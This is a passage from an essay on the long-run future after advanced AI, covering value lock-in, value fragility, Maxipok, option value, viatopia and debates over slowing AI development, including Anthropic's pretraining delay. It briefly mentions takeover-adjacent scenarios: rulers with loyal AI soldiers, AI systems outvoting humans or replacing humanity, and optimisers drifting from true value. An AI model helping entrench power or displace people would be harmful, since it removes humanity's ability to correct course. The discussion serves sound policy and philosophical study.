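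Rivals may find such protections easier to agree on before they know who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) argues for allowing at least some binding agreements early in the transition to advanced AI. The United States and China, for instance, could each promise the other a minimum share of future influence. Once one is clearly ahead, the terms are more likely to reflect bargaining power than mutual benefit.

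In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests protecting free speech and adopting international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that a central power able to limit competition between nations could impose one set of values on everybody. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they fear their own values would lose.

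That is a serious objection to a world regulator, but a weaker one to institutions that divide power. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in while neglecting the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue similarly in *Liberalism Forever*. They point out that Finnveden and colleagues' case for lock-in assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which nobody in history has had. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights help to prevent one from arising. They see no obvious path to such an institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies.

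Their argument depends on those safeguards surviving, and a government with loyal AI soldiers might find them easier to remove than past governments did. So the argument partly supports the case for making some of the safeguards permanent.

### Fixing procedures and leaving aims open

A middle course is to fix how a society makes decisions but not what it decides. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They note that this might require some of the same methods as locking in specific values, so the institution's designers would have to take care not to block progress.

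Goldstein and Salib defend a version of this course. They want markets and democracy to govern even the far future, but do not say what that future should contain. They argue, in part, that democracies can correct errors without anyone knowing the best policy in advance, because voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government. A democracy can also revise its own institutions, for example by amending its constitution. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct errors matters more in the far future, when people will be less sure which policies are good and a dictator might live for a very long time.

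In the model's terms, this course protects the pull instead of the point. But open debate may not pull towards the truth. Goldstein and Salib imagine a moral visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome arguments. His views are safe there, but they may die with him. An evangelist has to talk to people to win converts, and those conversations could change his own mind. Competition therefore favours people who expose their views to challenge. As Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, this leads to progress only if discussion favours true ideas over ones that are merely good at spreading. Discussion can fail to do this. In the model by Qiu and colleagues described in an earlier section, members never stop exchanging beliefs and still become more certain of a mistake.

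Procedures such as elections and markets are also proxies for value. An election records what voters want, which stands in for what would be good for everyone affected, including children and future generations who have no vote. Markets respond to what people are willing to pay for. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets can serve people well even if everyone is selfish, so a lock-in of poor values might do less harm than others fear. But they accept that this argument equates welfare with getting what one prefers. If a good life depends on pleasure, friendship or art whether or not people want them, a society could satisfy nearly every preference and still go badly wrong. Choosing a procedure therefore depends partly on a view about what is valuable.

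Like other proxies, a procedure can fail under pressure. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and in effect buy the election. Each voter would still have one vote, but the result would no longer reflect what most people wanted. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the share of votes that AI systems can cast, limiting how fast they reproduce, or requiring each new one to vary randomly in ideology. They also suggest requiring new AI systems to hold basic liberal values, which would fix some aims as well as procedures.

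They would put many of these rules beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. But no one can foresee every way of exploiting a voting system, so even permanent rules would need an amendment procedure, which a determined group could use to abolish them. Requiring a two-thirds majority in two successive elections, for example, would stop a brief enthusiasm from overturning the system, but it would also let a third of the voters block the repair of a bad rule.

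## How much value a slightly wrong objective would lose

Nobody who makes rules or values permanent can expect to get everything right. A society could safely settle on roughly good values if small mistakes would remove only a little of the future's potential value. But if small mistakes would remove nearly all of it, even an objective that almost everybody today would support could lose most of that value.

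The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the second possibility in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Unless detailed human values shape the future, he wrote, it will contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagined minds that share all our values but one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends, but did not care whether it really did, would spend its existence enjoying illusions. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

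He expects the loss to be permanent as well as large. He thinks the human taste for novelty is a quirk of evolution that not every intelligent system would develop. Most systems that maximise something would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. Nobody would have a reason to bring novelty back once it was no longer valued for its own sake.

These examples show that some omissions would be disastrous, but they don't show that every small error would be. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that the examples involve rather specific kinds of "slightly different". The closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the broader claim is "extremal Goodhart", which holds that a slightly wrong goal may lose all connection with true value once a powerful optimiser searches far beyond familiar situations. The state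 the optimiser selects would then be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter.

The weak step is the assumption that the connection breaks completely. In the earlier example of grant applications, even the highest scores remained a good guide when the errors followed a bell curve. The theorems on catastrophic proxies do not show that such proxies are likely. Carlsmith agrees that the argument is not conclusive and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the connection breaks.

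The danger also depends on the system's goal and on the values used to judge the outcome. A system built to make at least one paperclip meets its goal almost immediately, while one built to make as many as possible never stops. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would see little wrong with a universe full of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer.

### Other people's values

The argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with wonderful experiences in a simulation, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might see little value in the other's universe. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves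 after reading a book that changes them slightly. Carlsmith treats this as a reason to question the premises. He thinks a great many people would create futures far better than paperclips.

This loss could be avoided if people reached the same values after enough reflection. That could happen even if value is fragile, because small differences in values might be disastrous under heavy optimisation but disappear with further thought. But Carlsmith calls this convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

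Another hope is that no single agent will control the future. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop anyone from imposing their own. But Carlsmith doubts that dividing power would be enough by itself. If one AI system filled its share of the universe with staples and another with thumbtacks, the result might be little better than paperclips everywhere. Some of the agents would need good values and enough power to protect them, though they would not need to rule everyone else.

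A commenter on the essay thought that this kind of worry could also count against ordinary population growth, which adds people whose values differ from one's own but does not seem to make life worse for those already here. This is a fair reply to anyone who fears every new agent with different values, but it is less reassuring about agents who are far more powerful than people and have no interest in their welfare.

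### Moral catastrophes that nobody notices

Yudkowsky's dull universes would horrify most people. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that even futures that their inhabitants might love could easily miss most of the achievable value.

That claim depends on how they measure value. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means about as good as the best 0.01% of the ways things could go. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and so better than a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A near-best future is worth more than 0.9.

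Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today also fail to recognise great wrongs. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. Opponents of abortion see a moral catastrophe in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith. These views cannot all be right, but if even one is, most people are living alongside a great wrong without recognising it.

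Greater wealth and freedom might not solve the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live as they please, with no war and hardly any suffering. They then look for flaws that its inhabitants might never notice:

- **Digital minds.** If people own them like software, they may be much worse off than they could have been. If they get full voting rights, they may outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
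- **Well-being.** Today, better health and more money help people whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. An advanced society could design beings that have one of these without the others.
- **Scale.** If more happy lives make the world better, a utopia around one star loses almost everything that billions of galaxies could have offered. Nobody living there would feel the loss.

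No cautious choice avoids all these risks. For example, some environmentalists would think it best to leave distant galaxies untouched, but anyone who thinks flourishing lives are better than barren rock would consider that an enormous waste.

### Value as a product of factors

How much one such flaw would reduce the value of the future depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the parts may multiply together. They give the analogy of a person who has good relationships, money and physical health but suffers from severe depression. That person has only one problem, yet their well-being may be much closer to average than to excellent.

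Suppose a future has ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All ten at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

If value is the product of ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a society that scores 0.9 on every factor keeps only 35% of the possible value, and one that scores 0.7 keeps about 3%. If value is the average of those factors, the same societies keep 90% and 70%, and failing on a single factor loses at most a tenth of the possible value.

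Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw the scores at random. With five independent factors, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. The best one in a thousand is worth about 0.48, and only 1.5% of futures reach half of that. But the factors may not be independent. If a single cause, such as how carefully a society reasons, gave all five factors the same score, the average future would be worth 0.17, and about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best one in a thousand.

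One reader of the series objected that the model multiplies positive numbers, so it can never give a future a negative value, even though some futures would be worse than nothing. A civilisation might spread suffering wild animals across the galaxy. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two negatives multiply to a positive, so a future with two terrible features could count as good. In the original model, survival is better than extinction however badly a society goes wrong. But if futures can be worse than nothing, helping a badly mistaken civilisation last longer or spread further can do harm.

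### Fussy and easygoing views

The product is only a toy model, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral views make a mostly great future hard to reach. They call a view "fussy" if it makes such a future very unlikely (say, below 1%) when people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best, and "easygoing" if it makes such a future fairly likely.

The simplest fussy view is that value has no upper limit and doubles when the resources used to create it double. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A society that used every galaxy could still miss most of that value, because the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than most others.

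If value has an upper limit, a modest utopia might already come close to it. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so in practice this view works much like one with no limit.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on whether the formula is applied to good and bad things separately or together. Suppose *g* star systems of flourishing lives are worth *g*/(1 + *g*), so one is worth 0.5 and any number of them is worth less than 1. Suffering counts equally in the other direction. Suppose also that humanity settles all 10²² stars within reach, and that life is terrible around ten of them.

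- Counted separately, the good systems are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad ones −10/11, for a total of 0.09.
- Counted together, the ten bad systems cancel ten good ones, and the rest are still worth almost exactly 1.

The first method is fussy in a new way, since even one terrible star system in 10²² would halve the value of the future. Only the second method is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. Under this method, if a million galaxies of misery exactly balance the good galaxies, the future is worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy star system raises its value to 0.5. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the view may also favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future would outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

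"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that most plausible views are fussy. But fussy views have strange implications too. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this harder to accept than the sudden jump can reasonably keep an easygoing view.

Many people will be unsure which view is right, and averaging the views raises a further problem. Suppose someone gives equal weight to an unlimited view, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two limited views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia barely counts as mostly great. This assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it makes the weight of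 each view depend on astronomy. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging in this way would have had to cut the unlimited view's influence to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer give that view more influence, though they draw no strong conclusions from those methods.

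In Neth's terms, all of these are ideal losses. A common-sense utopia would be enormously better than the present, and would be a failure only in the sense that something far better was possible.

### Whether later generations would aim better

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, examines whether future people would likewise aim at a near-best future. That would require most of those with power to find the right moral view and care enough to act on it.

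People already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any goal. Disagreement may grow once people have plenty of them and must decide what to use them for. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people setting off from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find moral arguments that no human would have thought of. But people might ask them only how to get what they already want, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Great wealth might also make people more generous once their own needs were met, though the evidence from today's billionaires is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at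 a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them so alien that they would not want to act on them, or would avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing leads people with different starting points to exactly the same values. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best.

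One critic replies that people who sincerely want to do whatever is best should treat each other's opinions as evidence, so their views should converge as they share what they know. The critic accepts that this would not help people with fixed causes. If one person is devoted to chickens and another to cows, new information need not change what either wants. The dilemma is therefore a strong reason to doubt that nearly everyone will reach precisely the right view, though an easygoing view does not require them to.

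### Trading towards a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only some people aim at what is best and bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants there to be as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, people who cared about digital minds could pay others to treat them well, provided this was cheap.

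Trade achieves less when each side wants all the resources for a different purpose. Two people who want to fill the universe with temples to different gods have little to offer each other, even though their values look alike. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans something that only a minority recognises as valuable.

Threats could make bargaining harmful. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover handed over resources. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, a future in which people carried out even a few such threats could lose most of its value.

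MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. After hearing some of these arguments he moved closer to 10%, and after studying them he settled on 5% to 10%. These are personal judgements, but they matter for deciding what to work on. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and surviving futures achieve 10% of their potential, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk to survival would add 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72, or 36 times as much. This comparison doesn't account for how hard each problem is to solve.

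### When avoiding catastrophe is the proxy

Those figures count against Maxipok, a rule that has guided much thinking about the long-run future. Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Maxipok is itself a proxy for long-run value. It is easier to judge whether an action makes catastrophe less likely than how good the whole future will be.

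Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that following this proxy can do harm. In its main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the effects are:

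- **Avoiding catastrophe:** a 1-point higher chance of a future worth 100, a gain of 1.
- **Changing the surviving future:** a certain fall from 100 to 95, a loss of 5.

Maxipok recommends the world government, although choosing it lowers expected value from 99 to 95. The world government would be the better choice only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. Maxipok fails in the same way as the GDP maximiser, because the rule leaves out how good a surviving future is.

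The omission would be harmless if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because surviving futures would differ very little. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three reasons to believe it. First, any reasonably good society might gradually become a near-best one, but an immortal dictator might never learn what was good, or might not care. Second, value might have a low upper limit that most surviving societies would approach, but futures could still vary enormously in how bad they were. Third, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other likely use that nothing else mattered.

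MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about the third reason, which they say requires the best uses to be more than 1,000 times as good as the average of the other worthwhile uses. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But few people would exchange ten years at their happiest for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Their doubt is compatible with the argument of *No Easy Eutopia*, because a mostly great future would still be hard to reach if the best uses were only ten times better than the rest. In that case, though, the other uses would not be worthless.

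Even a 1,000-fold gap would not establish Dichotomy if different groups divided up space. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the value of the future would then depend on how much of it went to those who used it well. A group that controlled 30% of the resources and used them perfectly would secure about 30% of the possible value. Slightly increasing its share would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. A critic replied that the differences between a great many groups would average out, so most surviving futures would be worth about the same. But that average would depend on which values were common when people divided up space, so the reply works only if nobody can influence those values beforehand.

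Some people accept Maxipok because they think only extinction has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that the premise about extinction supports the narrower rule of keeping some civilisation of human origin alive. That rule would give no reason to prevent AI systems from replacing humanity, because their civilisation would have human origins too.

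Another critic thinks that MacAskill and Assadi attack too strong a version of Maxipok. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so showing that it sometimes fails does not prove that another rule would work better. The critic also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

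This reply saves the rule in many cases but makes it harder to apply. Extinction is easy to recognise, but deciding whether a constitution or a law on digital minds would destroy 90% of future value requires the judgement that the proxy was meant to avoid. Even then, the rule doesn't cover smaller losses that add up. If ten permanent decisions each destroyed a tenth of the remaining value, none would count as a catastrophe, but together they would leave only about 35% of the original value.

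Maxipok has the practical advantage that rivals can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to risk human extinction, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. Maxipok may therefore be a good basis for a treaty between them but a poor way to decide whether to create a permanent world government.

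## The value of keeping options open

People can gain by putting off a choice they cannot undo if they expect to understand it better later. For example, nobody has to decide today whether the world should have a permanent government. In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out how to measure the gain from waiting.

### What waiting is worth

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and recommends the road if the total is positive. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion.

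Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone for the present. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns how much the land would be worth from then on if developed and if preserved. A planner who ignores this future learning values the later period at the larger of the two expected values. A planner who takes it into account uses the expected value of whichever use turns out to be better. Option value is the difference:

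option value = E[max(developed, preserved)] − max(E[developed], E[preserved])

Here E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Option value can never be negative, because a planner who learns first can still make the choice they would have made in advance, and will change it only if the alternative turns out to be better.

The same formula applies to larger choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity can commit itself permanently to one of two futures. Future A is certain to be worth 100. Future B is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40, so its expected value is 110, and a society that had to commit now should choose it. If the society could first find out what B was worth, it would choose B at 180 and A otherwise, for an average of 140, which makes waiting worth 30 more than committing now.

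That is an upper limit, because it assumes that nothing is lost by waiting and that waiting reveals the truth for certain. If the evidence was right only 80% of the time, learning first would yield 126, a gain of 16. At 60% the gain would be 2. Below about 57% it would be zero, because the society would choose B even after discouraging evidence. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost–benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce people's ignorance.

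Option value grows with the spread of possible outcomes. If B were worth either 220 or 0, its average would still be 110, but learning first would now be worth 50. On the "fussy" moral views in the last section, futures that look equally pleasant can differ enormously in value, so being able to choose between them after learning more could be worth a great deal.

Economists have rarely measured option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified protecting more forest but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. Option value mattered far more in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. On average, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year's chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

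The formula above applies to all-or-nothing choices. If a society can commit partly, the case for holding back is less certain. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption today for consumption later.

### When waiting goes wrong

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the choice will disappear during the wait. A hostile group might seize power, a catastrophe might happen, or people's values might drift until they no longer want the better future.

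Suppose a delay that goes wrong ends in an outcome worth 50, and let p be the chance that people use the delay well. Waiting then yields 140p + 50(1 − p), while committing to B now yields 110, so waiting is better only if p is more than two thirds. If p is 60%, waiting yields 104, so the society should commit to B now even though the formula for option value still gives 30.

The threshold depends on how bad a failed delay would be:

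| Value of a failed delay | Chance of success needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 90 | 40% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 0 | 79% |

A longer wait gives more time for things to go wrong. If a failed delay is worth 50 and the chance of failure is 1% a year, waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if it arrives within about 40 years. If society could reduce the risk to 0.1% a year, the limit would rise to about 400 years. People who want time to think therefore have a strong reason to make the world safer first.

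Committing early can also fail, and the figure of 110 holds only if a society that chooses B is sure to get it. If the attempt had only an 80% chance of success and otherwise ended at 50, committing would yield 98, and waiting would need a success rate of only about 53% to match it.

It is also not always obvious which course counts as waiting. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, postponing action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows warming that may be irreversible. Similarly, a government that postpones a decision about AI while companies continue to build it may be letting those companies decide.

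### The long reflection and viatopia

Bostrom, who proposed Maxipok, applied this reasoning to humanity as a whole in 2013. He argued that if people are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, their ability to recognise value and to steer the future towards it. These two abilities correspond to the two conditions in Fisher's account, in which postponing a choice is useful only if people will learn something in the meantime and will still be free to act on it.

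Ord and MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good life and a flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia. In the version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* with readers' comments, MacAskill (2026) adds that the reflection might not take long, because superintelligent systems could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. A shorter reflection would be much safer. At a 1% annual risk of disaster, a ten-year reflection has about a 90% chance of finishing without one, compared with 37% for a century-long reflection.

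Another possible form is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different visions of the good life, people are free to leave, and no community can impose its vision on the others. It would let humanity try several ways of life at once and compare the results.

Forethought's *Viatopia* contrasts the idea with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim directly for it, although past attempts have gone badly. Supporters of what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" distrust such visions and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill compares this approach to hill climbing, which can stop at a local optimum. He thinks it would also give too little guidance during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would need attention at once.

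A viatopian instead tries to put society in a good position to choose. MacAskill compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career to pursue but knows that a good education will keep many open. For a society, the equivalent might be wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, which are useful whatever people decide to aim for. He adds conditions that would help people aim well, such as debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

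A reader of the essay asked when the viatopian approach would lead to different decisions from piecemeal reform, which deals with urgent problems one by one and also favours wealth and safety. The essay's clearest example is the speed of AI development. A piecemeal reformer might want to accelerate AI to cure diseases, while a viatopian might want to slow down and first improve people's wisdom and ability to coordinate.

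The same reader suggested that well-regulated markets might already be a path to viatopia. Ord replied that economic theory proves less about markets than people often think. Even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which could be true of a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones. The reader agreed that governments would also have to redistribute wealth.

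Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The education analogy is a fair answer for some items on the list, since people with different ideals can agree that a nuclear war would be a setback. But it is a weak answer for the debates, because people who disagree about values often also disagree about which arguments are better.

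MacAskill's precise definition is also very demanding, since it requires a viatopia to have at least half the expected value of a guarantee of the best feasible future. By his own estimate of how much of its potential the future will achieve if humanity survives, the present world is nowhere near that standard.

### Measures that would keep options open

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) introduces a series that ends with the essay "How to Make the Future Better". That essay groups four measures under the heading of keeping options open: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

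Preventing autocracy comes first because one ruler with loyal AI soldiers could close off everyone else's options at once. Rules for space would deal with a slower version of the same problem, because the first division of star systems could be permanent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies. An agreement to delay settling other star systems would give people time to decide how to share them.

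Explicitly temporary commitments would stop a minority from preserving a bad rule. For example, a law might expire after 20 years unless a majority renewed it. Such a clause could be useful for decisions people have to make before they understand the subject, such as whether digital minds should vote.

But good rules can expire too. If a protection had a 90% chance of renewal each time, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. Expiry dates are therefore a poor choice for a ban on slavery. Whether a rule lapses on schedule also depends on who holds power at the time. Leaders with temporary emergency powers could use them to secure an extension, which is how MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" begins.

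### The cost of delay and rivals who don't wait

Slowing AI may harm many people by delaying cures. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay is only one part in 100 million of it, but people could die in those ten years from diseases that AI might have cured. How much delay is acceptable therefore depends partly on how much weight people give to those now alive. Amodei accepts this harm and still argues for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

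Waiting preserves a choice only if no rival makes it in the meantime. If a society has four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is 66%. That is slightly below the two-thirds threshold in the example, even if nothing else goes wrong.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a situation where all would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose experiments with reward models were discussed earlier, signed a petition for a slower pace and compared a coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced his company to pause its own training.

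According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic provided a small test of what one company can achieve alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the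 delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect in a model by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay applies to one training run, and Amodei's company is continuing its other research.

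Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. He proposed that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates for these measures are larger:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
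| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The waiting periods have more effect than the pretraining delay because the estimates assume that the waits apply repeatedly throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by this estimate even a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year. Both sets of figures come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

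The estimate of two to three days concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safety work people do before then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing capabilities to projects that include alignment. Six weeks of work by 100 people is more than 11 person-years. Depending on what those people achieve, the move could raise the chance of using a delay well even if it hardly lengthens the delay.

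Some readers of the announcement doubted that the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had criticised an earlier slowdown on more general grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", which individual companies' ad hoc decisions could not provide.

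Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time the world needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants legislation to slow the leading American companies, and had earlier called for coordination with China as well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as competition allowed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. A delay that long is closer to what a serious period of reflection would need,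 but no single company could bring it about.

### Whether anyone can steer so far ahead

Even a long delay would achieve little if nobody could influence what came after it. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that trying to improve the distant future is much less likely to work than trying to prevent extinction. The most plausible causes of extinction are well known, and people have some idea how to avoid them. But nobody has successfully guided a complex civilisation over thousands of years, and most attempts to improve the future would plausibly help in some scenarios and do harm in others. MacAskill concedes much of this. He considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his approach, and because of them he isn't confident that improving futures in which we survive should take priority over ensuring survival.

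One commenter in the discussion suggests that people could build powerful AI agents with well-understood goals that never changed unpredictably, and that these agents would then determine what happened. Another says more generally that technology may make it easier to design lasting institutions. Davidmanheim answers that without much more progress in alignment, powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome.

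These replies appeal to lock-in to show that lasting influence is possible, so they defend steering towards a particular future better than they defend leaving many open. Keeping options open requires less foresight, because people don't need to know which future is best to see that a permanent dictatorship would rule out most possible futures. But they still have to predict which measures would prevent dictatorship, and a world government set up for that purpose might become a dictatorship itself.

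### Whether later people would choose well

The formula for option value assumes that whoever chooses later will pick the better future. In the example, learning first yields 140 only if people choose B when it is worth 180 and A when B is worth 40. If they choose the worse future 43% of the time, the advantage over committing now disappears. If they toss a coin, the result is 105, which is worse than committing to B without learning first.

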